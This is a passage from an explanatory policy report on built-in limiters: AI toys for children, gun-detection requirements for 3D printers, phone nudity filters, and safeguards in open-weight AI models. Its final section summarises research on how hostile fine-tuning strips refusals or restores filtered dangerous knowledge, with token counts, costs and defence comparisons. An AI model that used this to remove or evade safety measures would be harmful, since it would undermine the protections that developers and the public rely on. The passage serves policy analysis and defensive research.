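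Children's attachment is a better reason for these laws. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the Senate that many psychological theories consider young children's bonds with their caregivers broadly important to development. He said the effects of bots interfering with those bonds were unknown but probably damaging. In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argued that the toys can create false trust and take away from time children spend with other people.

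If attachment is the danger, a toy can do harm even when its filter works perfectly. Miko's website described Miko 3 as "built to be your new best friend", so the company was selling attachment as a feature. That explains why both states defined the banned toys by the relationship they offer rather than by what they say. But evidence of lasting harm is still limited, because the toys are too new for long-term studies of children.

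### The case against a ban

Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, opposed the California bill while it was in the legislature. He argues that a ban will prevent the research that could show whether it is justified. Researchers can observe how a child reacts to a toy during an afternoon in a laboratory, but they have to study children at home to learn how a year of use affects them.

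His point about laboratory studies is right, but the bans don't make home studies impossible. New York was the second state to pass one, so researchers can still study families who buy the toys elsewhere and compare them with families in the two states with bans. The bans would be a much greater obstacle if most other states copied them. WXXI News' *New York bans AI chatbot toys* reports that Pennsylvania is already considering its own moratorium.

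Hinduja's second argument is that PIRG's exposure of Kumma led to improvements within weeks, without a ban. Miko 3 also supports this argument, since it became less clingy and gained an off switch after PIRG criticised it. But the Alilo bunny failed PIRG's tests in 2025 and again in 2026. PIRG can test only a handful of toys each year, while China alone has more than 1,500 AI toy companies. Publicity also works best on companies with a brand to protect, because a seller without one can relist the same toy under another name.

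He also objects that a ban gives companies no reason to improve, because a company that spends money on working parental controls loses its sales along with one that provides none. This is the best argument against California's approach, particularly for older children.

Hinduja adds that children will still have chatbots on phones and tablets, where parents may not see a transcript. In his survey, three in five American teenagers had used a chatbot, and nearly half of those reported at least one harmful experience. His argument applies to the 13-to-15-year-olds covered by California's law, but much less to a four-year-old who doesn't have a phone.

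### Standards as an alternative

The Toy Association, the American industry's trade group, opposes moratoriums. It wants more study of the toys' safety and has written guidelines for companies that make them. Guidelines could help a well-meaning toymaker that doesn't know how to test a chatbot. But they are voluntary, and companies that make the least safe toys are the most likely to ignore them.

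Cambridge researchers conducted the first systematic study of generative AI toys and children under five. They found that the toys might support language development but often misunderstood children and responded badly to their emotions (CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026)). They called for stronger measures: enforceable standards, testing with real children before a toy goes on sale, and clear labels. To address the failures PIRG found, the standards would have to require hour-long test conversations, repeated many times, and retesting whenever the company changed the model.

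Both states have gone further than Common Sense Media, which advises avoiding the toys for children five and under and being cautious from six to twelve. That division seems sensible. A temporary ban is easy to defend for the youngest children, who can't tell a parent that a conversation has gone wrong. For a ten-year-old, an enforceable standard would protect the child and still reward companies that meet it.

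### Toys that families already own

The bans apply to making and selling toys, so a family that already has an AI bear can keep it. Neither law, as commentators describe it, requires companies to recall such toys or improve their filters. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's took down listings for toys that PIRG had flagged in 2026, but the talking pandas they had already sold still work.

These toys depend on companies that may soon have less reason to maintain them. A toymaker that can no longer sell in two large states might keep its service running but stop testing it. If it closes its servers, a toy that relies on them will lose both its filters and its ability to talk. That is at least safe, but the family will have paid a high price for an ordinary stuffed animal. A model provider may also retire the model that the toymaker tested, and the replacement could answer the same child differently.

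Parents can turn off the chatbot if the toy has a switch for it, and read the transcripts if they are accurate. They should also be careful about passing a toy with long-term memory to a younger child, and with the GoLabs panda, turning it off first wouldn't be enough.

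## Gun-blocking software in 3D printers

A 3D printer builds solid objects from a digital design, usually by laying down thin layers of melted plastic. Some cost only a few hundred dollars. People use 3D printers to make toys, prosthetic limbs and aircraft parts, but the printers can also make guns and gun parts. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that may eventually require new printers to check every design and refuse to print a gun. Like a toy's content filter, this limiter would have to judge content, but it would check shapes instead of sentences. Neither state requires it yet, and both laws allow for the possibility that it can't be done.

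### Checking a design before it prints

Someone who wants to print a coat hook starts with a file that describes its shape. A program called a slicer, which usually runs on a computer, divides the shape into horizontal layers and converts them into instructions, which the printer's firmware carries out.

A gun detector could run in the slicer, where it would examine the shape, or in the printer's firmware, where it would examine the instructions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, describes both designs. A detector in the slicer requires the printer to reject instructions from any other program, because owners could otherwise switch to a different slicer. A detector in the firmware can check every job, but it has to work out the shape from a long list of movements.

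The detector also needs a way to recognise gun parts. It could compare each design with a library of known gun-part designs and reject anything similar. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026) describes a version that compares shapes, dimensions and other structural features, so a design wouldn't have to match a known file exactly to be rejected. The detector could instead use a trained classifier, an AI model that has learned from examples to tell gun parts from other objects.

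A library of known gun designs won't catch a design that resembles nothing in it. A classifier might recognise a new design, but TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* points out that automated analysis can mistake ordinary tubes, brackets and levers for gun parts.

The usual precedent for gun-blocking software is the photocopier. Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes, often because they detect a pattern of small circles that central banks print on the notes for this purpose. Nobody designing an illegal gun will add such a mark. A gun part can also look different and still work, whereas a forged note has to look like the original. Copiers are evidence that people will buy a machine that blocks certain jobs, but they are little guide to how well a printer could recognise a gun.

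### When a detector is right 99% of the time

If gun parts are rare, most of the jobs that even an accurate detector stops will be lawful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one print job in 100,000 is a gun part and that the detector correctly identifies 99% of gun parts and 99% of lawful jobs. In ten million jobs, it would catch 99 of the 100 gun parts. It would also stop about 100,000 lawful jobs, or about a thousand for each gun part caught.

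The detector could be wrong about only one lawful job in 100,000 if it were to stop just one lawful job for each gun part. The ratio also depends heavily on how common gun parts are. If they made up one job in 1,000, the same 99% detector would stop about ten lawful jobs for each gun part.

Even at a thousand to one, an individual owner would see few wrongful refusals. Someone who prints 100 different objects a year would get about one. Many people also download the same popular designs, so correcting one mistake about a coat hook could fix the problem for everyone who prints it. A school or print shop with 10,000 jobs a year would get about 100 wrongful refusals, and its staff would soon assume that every refusal was a mistake.

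### New York's working group

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives the timetable. State agencies and the state university must convene a working group of experts within 90 days of the law taking effect. The group then has up to a year to recommend standards, including safeguards against bypassing the blocker. The state's criminal justice division has another nine months to issue rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that.

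If everyone uses the full time allowed, these steps take about three years, so the ban would start in 2029. But if the group reports that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group decides it is.

The digital-rights group EFF (2026) warned before the law passed that incumbent manufacturers could dominate the working group, since they stand to profit from shutting out competitors and locking in customers. It also complained that the bill didn't require peer review, and neither does the enacted text. The worry about manufacturers is reasonable because the same group judges feasibility and recommends the standards. A company that sells detection software would gain if the group found the technology feasible, and would also gain from influencing the standards.

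The law also lets the state build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized guns, and share it with printer makers and software developers, who would need something like it to test a detector. Because the library would gather in one place the files that the state wants to keep out of circulation, the law requires safeguards against unauthorised access and misuse.

The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans anyone from selling or delivering a printer in the state without blocking technology, unless the buyer has both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence and the attorney general approves the purchase in writing. The attorney general can go to court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by one can sue. The fixed penalty of $5,000 per product applies only to "gun industry members", so whether an ordinary printer company would have to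 pay it depends on how another part of state law defines that term.

California's law covers only machines that build objects up in layers, while New York's also covers machines that cut objects out of solid material, such as computer-controlled mills.

### California's wait for a standard

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2047 on 26 September 2026, along with nine other gun bills, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). The law depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), sets out these steps:

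1. From 1 July 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for gun-blocking technology in 3D printers.
2. If it has, the department decides whether the standard shows that the technology is feasible.
3. If so, the department must publish minimum performance standards within 24 months.
4. One year after it publishes them, selling a printer that doesn't meet them becomes unlawful.

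If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to check. It can continue, but if it stops, the law might never affect a printer.

The California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 30 June, says committee staff had received information that ASTM would publish its standard only a few months before September 2028. If that is right and the department takes the full 24 months, California's sales ban would start around the middle of 2031, about two years after New York's.

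ASTM works by consensus, so printer companies that take part in its work and dislike the law may have a reason to let the discussion run past July 2029. Under New York's timetable, companies can't avoid a requirement through a similar delay, but the state's working group can still conclude that blocking isn't feasible.

A mandate that depends on a finding about technology can still take effect. California's rules on microstamping, in which a gun marks each spent cartridge case with a tiny code, also depended on the state's Department of Justice finding the technology viable. The department did so in July 2025, according to its *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*.

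### How AB 2047 changed

The June version of AB 2047 was much more demanding. For each model, makers would have had to submit an attestation that they had installed and tested the blocker. The department would have published a list of those models, and selling an unlisted printer would have become unlawful in December 2029. Government lawyers could have sought up to $25,000 for each violation.

The legislature dropped all of this in favour of the ASTM procedure. The department may still set up a self-certification scheme but doesn't have to. The enacted law makes it unlawful to sell a non-compliant printer but specifies no penalty. California's general law against unlawful business practices might fill the gap, but a penalty of $25,000 a printer would have been clearer to a company deciding whether to comply.

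The final law is stricter about exemptions. The June version exempted printers made exclusively for aerospace, biomedical, automotive and engineering companies. The enacted text exempts only printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, though the department may add other exceptions. The enacted text is not limited to consumer printers, although *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), a press release from Everytown, the gun-control group that sponsored the bill, describes it as covering "consumer 3D printers". The legislature also removed the exemptions for police and licensed gunmakers. Read literally, the law would stop a licensed gunmaker from buying a printer that can make guns, a problem the department will presumably want to fix.

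The June version would also have made it a misdemeanour to knowingly disable or circumvent the blocker "with intent to manufacture firearms". Knowingly selling a modified printer with intent to facilitate unlawful gunmaking would have been a crime too. The Public Safety Committee's staff thought these intent requirements would protect hobbyists who modify their printers for other reasons.

Neither crime is in the enacted text. The amendments of 2 July apparently removed them, and LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026) shows that the final act adds only to the state's Civil Code. An owner who disables the blocker therefore commits no offence under AB 2047, whatever the reason. New York's two sections on printers don't punish owners for doing so either.

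California already makes it a crime to print a gun without a state manufacturing licence, so prosecutors can charge someone who disables the blocker and then prints one. The dropped crime would therefore have helped mainly when police found a disabled blocker and evidence of a plan to print a gun, but no printed gun. It would not have applied to an owner who disabled the blocker because the software kept rejecting coat hooks.

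### Printers that people already own

Neither law requires owners to add a blocker to a printer they already have or to stop using it. TechRadar describes existing machines in California as exempt, which is true only while the owner keeps them.

The June version of AB 2047 let people resell older printers privately. The enacted version has no such exemption. Once its sales ban begins, the ban will apply to any transfer "for consideration", meaning in exchange for something of value. An owner could then give away an old printer but not sell it, unless the department makes an exception. New York's ban covers anyone who sells or "delivers" an unequipped printer, which might include giving one away.

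Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, estimates that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. Printers without blocking software will therefore remain common for years after any ban starts, and people in other states will still be able to buy new ones without it. Manufacturers could add the software to older printers through a remote update, but neither law requires this.

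### What the recovery figures leave out

Homemade guns without serial numbers, often called ghost guns, are hard for police to trace, and people can make them without passing a background check. Supporters of the laws especially worry about teenagers. In February 2026 investigators arrested a San Jose teenager who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in his bedroom. Police in New York say that whoever killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in 2024 probably used a printed gun.

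The statistics are less clear than these cases. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 2047, told the Senate committees that recoveries of printed guns had risen by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. The figure comes from Everytown, whose report used data from twenty cities, according to her office's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation* (2026). A 1,000% rise could be from 10 guns to 110 or from 1,000 to 11,000, and her statement doesn't give the numbers. Police may also have become better at recognising printed guns.

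Police forces recovered and reported about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to federal figures cited by Lieb. These totals include guns assembled from kits, and the federal report doesn't show how many were 3D-printed.

California's figures also count kit-built and 3D-printed guns together. Police there recovered three ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, when they made up 18.5% of the guns recovered in connection with crime. Recoveries then fell by 23% by 2023, possibly in part because the state tightened its rules on gun parts in 2022. If kits are now harder to get, some people may be switching to printers, as supporters fear, but the combined total can't show whether they are.

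Bauer-Kahan also cited a raid in Santa Rosa in which police seized three printers and 167 guns, 150 of them with obliterated serial numbers. Those 150 guns must once have had serial numbers, so most of them probably weren't made on the printers.

New York should eventually have better data. Its police agencies will have to report the printed guns they recover, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. If reporting starts well before the sales ban, the state will also have a baseline for judging whether the blocker made any difference.

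### Would it stop anyone?

David Tobin, who runs the Community Manufacturing Initiative, argues that the state should enforce its existing laws, because printing these guns is already illegal. But police often discover the crime only after someone has printed the gun. Everytown presents the blocker as a way to stop the gun from being made.

The blocker would have the best chance of stopping people who make little effort. Barros Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, explains that supporters are counting on the added difficulty to discourage most would-be gunmakers. A curious 15-year-old who downloads a well-known design and can't print it may well give up, but the San Jose teenager with 27 guns and two printers probably wouldn't have.

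Critics reply that evading the detector will soon take less effort. A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups told the California Senate that people could alter designs to evade it and share them widely. As with the mining limiter, one skilled person could do the work for everyone else. The state could add each new design to the library only after finding it, and printers would need regular updates to recognise it.

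People in the industry disagree about whether the technology is ready. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops geometric search software, told Lieb that the method is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem", though his company would benefit if legislators believed him. Decker's association supports both states' efforts, yet he told Lieb "it's not going to work" and called the legislation more of a political statement. The association's support makes his doubts hard to dismiss as lobbying, although that support would be more convincing if the association had nothing to gain from the mandate.

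Supporters can answer that both laws impose a duty only if the technology proves feasible, but neither law specifies how accurate a feasible detector must be. Each defines blocking technology as something that makes the printer check every file before printing it, which even a poor detector could do. The June version of AB 2047 required limits on how often the detector could wrongly block a lawful design or miss a gun, but the enacted version leaves this to the department.

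### Open-source firmware

Many hobbyists use printers with open-source firmware, which anyone can read, change and install, so an owner could remove a blocker from it. A maker could prevent this by designing its printers to accept only signed firmware, but owners could then no longer repair or improve the software themselves. People can also build their own printers from common components.

The June version of AB 2047 directed the department to consider open-source designs if they were at least as effective and as hard to defeat as closed ones. Open-source software would have difficulty meeting that test because it is meant to let the owner change it. The enacted version doesn't mention open source, so a future standard could include a workable compromise or effectively require locked printers.

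Locking every printer would be a heavy restriction for a limiter that mainly stops casual users. A blocker that an expert can remove would still stop a curious 15-year-old, and it would let hobbyists modify their machines.

### Privacy and the spread to other objects

To find a gun part, the detector has to examine every design, including those for medical devices and unreleased products. The coalition argues that printers have too little computing power to do this, so manufacturers would have to send every job to their own servers, where they could monitor it.

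That goes too far, because a slicer usually runs on an ordinary computer with much more computing power than the printer, and the detector could run there too without sending the design anywhere. Neither law requires this. EFF complained that the New York proposal had no safeguards against the most surveillance-heavy approaches, and the enacted text didn't add any for print jobs. A standard that required local checking would address most of the privacy objection, though the library on each computer would need frequent updates.

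Critics also fear that the system will be used to block objects other than guns. Once every printer compares designs with a list of forbidden objects, more could be blocked just by adding them to the list. Barros Farrar mentions repair parts, fan art of popular characters and the whistles that protesters printed for demonstrations against immigration raids as possible additions. A company that sells expensive spare parts would have an interest in blocking printed copies.

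Supporters reply that no expansion to other designs is planned and that guns are an unusually strong case. Both points are fair, but a later legislature could still extend the list, and a maker could still block other designs voluntarily. A rule that the mandatory blocker may check only for guns would protect owners better than a statement about current plans.

The laws may face constitutional challenges as well. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, AB 2047 poses little difficulty under the right to bear arms because it regulates the sale of machines rather than guns. The analysis describes the free speech question as less certain, because courts disagree about when computer code counts as speech. The National Rifle Association disagrees on gun rights and calls homemade firearms a "time-honored American tradition".

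## Safeguards in AI models that run on the owner's phone or computer

The filters in AI toys mostly run on a company's servers, but some AI models are small enough to run entirely on a phone or home computer. Owners can't always change a model that runs on their own device. On a locked phone, the maker controls the operating system, so it can build in a filter, stop other software from bypassing it, and replace it with a remote update. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to a computer has a complete copy, and nobody can force an update on it.

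Nudity filters on children's phones depend on the maker's control of the phone. The refusals in an open-weight chatbot have no such protection.

### How a phone recognises nudity

A nudity detector is a trained classifier, like those that could look for gun parts in 3D-printer designs. It gives higher scores to pictures that seem to contain nudity. If the phone's operating system finds that a picture's score is above a threshold, the phone blurs the picture or refuses to show, send or save it. A lower threshold catches more nudity but also blocks more harmless pictures, such as holiday photos.

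Apple's version, Communication Safety, checks pictures and videos in Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime and a few other Apple services. Other companies' apps get the check only if their developers adopt Apple's software for it. When the phone detects nudity, it blurs the image, warns the child and offers to message a trusted adult.

Communication Safety is on by default for under-18s with current software, and a parent can switch it off in the phone's settings. Teenagers aged 13 and over can override it and view a flagged image after the warnings. For younger children it is close to a hard limit if the family has set a passcode, because a parent must enter the passcode before the child can see the image.

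The detection happens on the phone. Apple receives neither the picture nor a notice of the detection unless the child chooses to report the sender. The feature doesn't automatically notify parents either.

Engadget's *Apple introduces age verification for iCloud accounts in the UK* reports that iOS 26.4 asks people in the UK to prove their age by linking a credit card or scanning an ID, unless Apple already has a payment method on file that proves it. For under-18s and adults who haven't verified their age, the phone turns on Communication Safety and a web filter.

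### The HMD Fuse

The HMD Fuse, which went on sale in Britain in August 2025, applies its filter much more widely. Its Finnish maker, HMD, called it the first smartphone for children to block nude content across the camera and apps (HMD, 2025). The blocking software, HarmBlock, comes from the British company SafeToNet. It takes up only about 35 megabytes, according to Stuff. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, helped train HarmBlock.

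TechRadar's *'It could change lives'* reports that the software blocks or deletes nude images within seconds of detecting them, even in live streams and video calls. That is fast enough to delete a photo before a child can be talked into sending it, but viewers of a live stream may already have seen or recorded the nudity.

The phone cost £30 upfront and from £33 a month at launch, according to Vodafone (2025). Once a parent links it to their own phone, it starts with no internet access, social apps or app store, and the parent can relax the restrictions as the child gets older. Vodafone's announcement doesn't specify whether parents can switch off the nudity filter.

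SafeToNet claims that its filter is more than 97% accurate overall under controlled conditions and more than 90% accurate when people tested the phone freely. These are the company's own figures, and they are difficult to interpret without knowing which images it used. Suppose a child's phone handles 1,000 pictures, ten of which contain nudity. A detector that never blocked anything would be 99% accurate but would miss all ten. One with 90% accuracy would make 100 mistakes, but a parent couldn't tell from the percentage whether it had missed all ten nude pictures or none. SafeToNet could resolve this by publishing how many nude images the filter misses and how many ordinary ones it blocks.

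### Britain's plan for every child's phone

The British government wants filters like this on all children's phones and tablets. At first it only asked manufacturers to add them voluntarily, according to PhoneArena's *Proposal would force Apple and Google to block explicit images*. On 8 June 2026 it gave Apple and Google three months to act or face legislation. In *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, the Home Office threatened fines and, as a last resort, criminal liability for executives. It also complained that Apple's filter didn't cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging services, so children could still take and view nude images.

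On 8 September Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told Parliament that both companies had developed meaningful changes to their operating systems, including blocking some images instead of blurring them. But she said the proposals "do not meet the scale of this crisis" and promised a law, as Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records. She said the government would reconsider if the companies solved the problem first.

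Under the principles in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), the phone must block nude images in every feature, including the camera and other companies' apps. The filter must be on by default, and users should be able to lift it only by proving they are adults. Apple's settings now let parents switch off the filter for a 16-year-old they think can do without it, but under these principles they apparently no longer could.

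These are still plans. Nandy declined to give a timetable and said the government hadn't decided which devices the law would cover, according to The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids’ devices* (2026). The device rules had been announced but not enacted when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed the year's changes on 10 November in *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026).

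In June the government said the rules would apply to phones people already own as well as new ones. Remote updates make this possible, and they are the main advantage of regulating a locked device. But many children get hand-me-down phones that are too old to receive updates.

### Privacy, mistakes and the wrong phones

Child-safety organisations support the plan, while privacy experts warn about scanning (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*). The supporters include the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which had recommended such blocking before the June announcement (*On-device nudity detection has 'powerful role to play'*, 2026). They argue that blocking an image as a child takes it prevents the blackmail that can follow, whereas removing it from the internet comes too late. In 2024, 91% of the abuse reports the IWF recorded contained images that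 children had made of themselves, often because somebody had groomed or pressured them.

The privacy objection is partly about the pictures and partly about proof of age. On-device detection addresses the concern about pictures fairly well, as long as the phone doesn't report what it finds. But the maker can use an update to change what the phone looks for and whether it reports it. Apple's latest software already looks for gore and violence as well as nudity, which seems sensible, but a government could order a less welcome extension. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to have iPhones scan for child abuse material, then dropped it. A law that required blocking and expressly banned reporting would make the promise of privacy much firmer.

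Requiring proof of age is harder to defend. Big Brother Watch's *Apple’s New iPhone Update Is Restricting Internet Freedom in the UK* (2026) argues that Apple's checks threaten privacy, free expression and equal access to information. An adult with no credit card or suitable ID may be unable to turn off restrictions meant for children. The government could reduce this problem by requiring phone makers to offer several ways to prove age, including some that don't leave them with a copy of a passport.

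A filter's mistakes matter more if nobody can overrule it. A 17-year-old who needs to send a doctor a photo of a rash can't overrule it by proving she is an adult. If the government keeps to its principles, the filter would have to classify her photo correctly or the law would need an exception for medical use.

The plan also covers only children's devices. Jess Phillips, a former minister for child protection, wants every phone, laptop and tablet sold in Britain to block child abuse material, according to Villa Ángela Prensa's *Un exministro pide que la tecnología telefónica bloquee las transmisiones en directo*, an Argentine news report. The report cites IWF research from 2025 suggesting that about three-quarters of such material probably came from adults' devices. That is hard to reconcile with the 91% figure, though one may count images and the other reports. Adults couldn't turn off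 Phillips's proposed filter by proving their age, so it could wrongly block family photos on anyone's device.

### Refusals in a model anyone can download

An open-weight chatbot's learned refusals are stored in the same parameters as its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so the provider has no separate part to lock and can't stop owners from removing the refusals. A digital signature could prove that a copy is unaltered, but nothing makes the owner's computer check it.

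Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive changes to the parameters. They test a safeguard by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text, and measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the unwanted ability. They count the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the training in steps, each of which adjusts the parameters once.

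In 2024 most of this work tried to make a model that already had the dangerous knowledge resist tampering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, left one method from that period, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), out of their comparisons because earlier tests had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's other abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls TAR promising but early-stage, which is generous given those results. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model "unlearn" something withstand at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

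The likely reason is that these methods hide knowledge instead of removing it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes. Fine-tuning then only has to make the remaining biology knowledge usable again rather than teach it from the beginning.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of models from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Before training, a program searched the text for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded every such document, a little over 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict filter used a classifier to pick out the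 harmless ones and keep them for the final stage. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but isn't itself dangerous. The original questions were a poor test because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

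Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of this biology, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on roughly 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a trained model processes dangerous topics, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters because hobbyists and companies often fine-tune models without meaning any harm.

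Filtering has a serious weakness, though, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the conversation or that it finds with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood supplied information combined with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the information could also read it without the model. This limits the extra danger but doesn't remove it, since the model may explain a paper that the person couldn't follow alone.

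Filtering training text also seems to work for keeping knowledge out of a model, but not for controlling its general behaviour. To help with a pathogen, a model needs specific facts that appear in a small share of its training text. Abusive output doesn't require rare facts, and when other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour.

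Three hundred million tokens is less than 0.06% of the text the models originally trained on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The runs in *Deep Ignorance* took longer, about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, but plenty of people could still afford the computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle. The biology documents and test questions they used come from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

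### Stronger results in 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of only about 30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the most worrying models are far larger.

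The 7,000 figure measures how little medicine the model learned, not how much harder it became to tamper with. Rathi and Radford found their method about ten times as robust against hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning technique. They also found that filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which addresses the concern that a model must understand a danger to refuse it.

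In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of it in an extra step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting that text. At about a billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. At their smallest model size, suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed compared with filtering alone.

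A twentyfold improvement is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of 15 novels and about 0.01% of the model's original training text, so someone with a modest amount of relevant text could still undo the suppression. The number is smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests aren't comparable, so this doesn't mean that the method is weaker. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep.

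Even perfect filtering of training data can't guarantee that a model will be slow to learn the removed material later, according to a theoretical argument in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). The model may have picked up related skills from safe text, and the absence of the filtered documents doesn't determine how fast it would learn from similar ones.

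*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is cautious about these techniques. Major developers have begun to use them, and OpenAI reported that hostile fine-tuning didn't bring its open-weight gpt-oss models up to its threshold for high capability. But people can still disable safeguards by retraining models, and researchers have no reliable way to test how well a safeguard would hold up outside the laboratory. The later experiments with medicine don't overturn this conclusion, since they used small models and a stand-in subject. Few developers publish such tests, and *Open Technical Problems* could name only gpt-oss among the most capable open-weight models.

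### Who is responsible for a modified model

The AI Act's general supply-chain rule covers high-risk systems. But under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

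This test suits a company that rebuilds a model, but it rarely applies to someone who removes a safeguard. A third of the computing used for training in *Deep Ignorance* would be enough to process about 183 billion tokens. The hostile fine-tuning used about 1/600 of that, and older safeguards failed after much less. A person could therefore remove every refusal and publish the model without becoming its provider under the guidelines. The test would fit the danger better if it also covered changes that remove a safeguard, though it would then need an exception for researchers.

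A company that builds the altered model into a product can be liable for its defects under the EU's product-liability rules, even if the volunteers who supplied the model for free are not.

### Bans on tools for abusive images

For sexual images, lawmakers have gone beyond rules about providers. The EU law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Regulators can most easily enforce it against a company that sells an app or runs a website. When a person uses a downloaded model at home, there is no such company to act against, and the AI Act generally exempts purely personal use, so punishing that person falls mostly to national criminal law.

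Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. In December 2025 the government also promised to outlaw "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude.

A possession offence is unusual among the laws on limiters because it can apply to a file on someone's own computer before they have harmed anyone with it. Criminalising possession is easier to justify for a tool made to produce child abuse images than for a printer with a disabled gun blocker, because the tool has no innocent use. The offence should cover a model that someone has adapted to make these images, but not an ordinary image model that was designed for other purposes and could be misused.

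The same Act also covers some of the images. Wells reports in *UK government to ban porn depicting strangulation and incest from November* that new offences from 6 November 2026 include possessing realistic pornography in which adults pretend to be under 16, even if AI generated it. Websites also have duties, and Ofcom, the British regulator, expected them to use hash matching or something equally effective by the end of September. Hash matching compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known intimate images, so it can't recognise a fake that someone has just made at home.

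### Whether to release the weights

Developers who publish a model's parameters let outside researchers study it and people use AI without depending on a few large companies. A model on your own computer can also answer a question about your health without sending it to anyone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models would miss the real weakness, because customers can also remove safeguards from closed models that the provider lets them fine-tune.

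That last argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data, filter the resulting model's answers and close a customer's account, though it may do these things badly.

The main argument for restriction is that developers cannot undo a release, even if they discover a month later that the model gives real help with a biological weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* accepts that some models might enable acute misuse if developers released them openly, even with safeguards. However, restriction may only delay access to such models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones, so another company may soon publish what one withholds. A year's delay would still be useful if governments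 and hospitals used it to prepare.

Most models that fit on a phone are far less capable than the leading ones, and the benefits of releasing them openly probably outweigh the danger. The decision is harder for the most capable models. Before releasing one of those, a developer should at least fine-tune it as an attacker would and publish the results, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because the developer can no longer act on the results after release.

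## Speed, force and task limits in home robots

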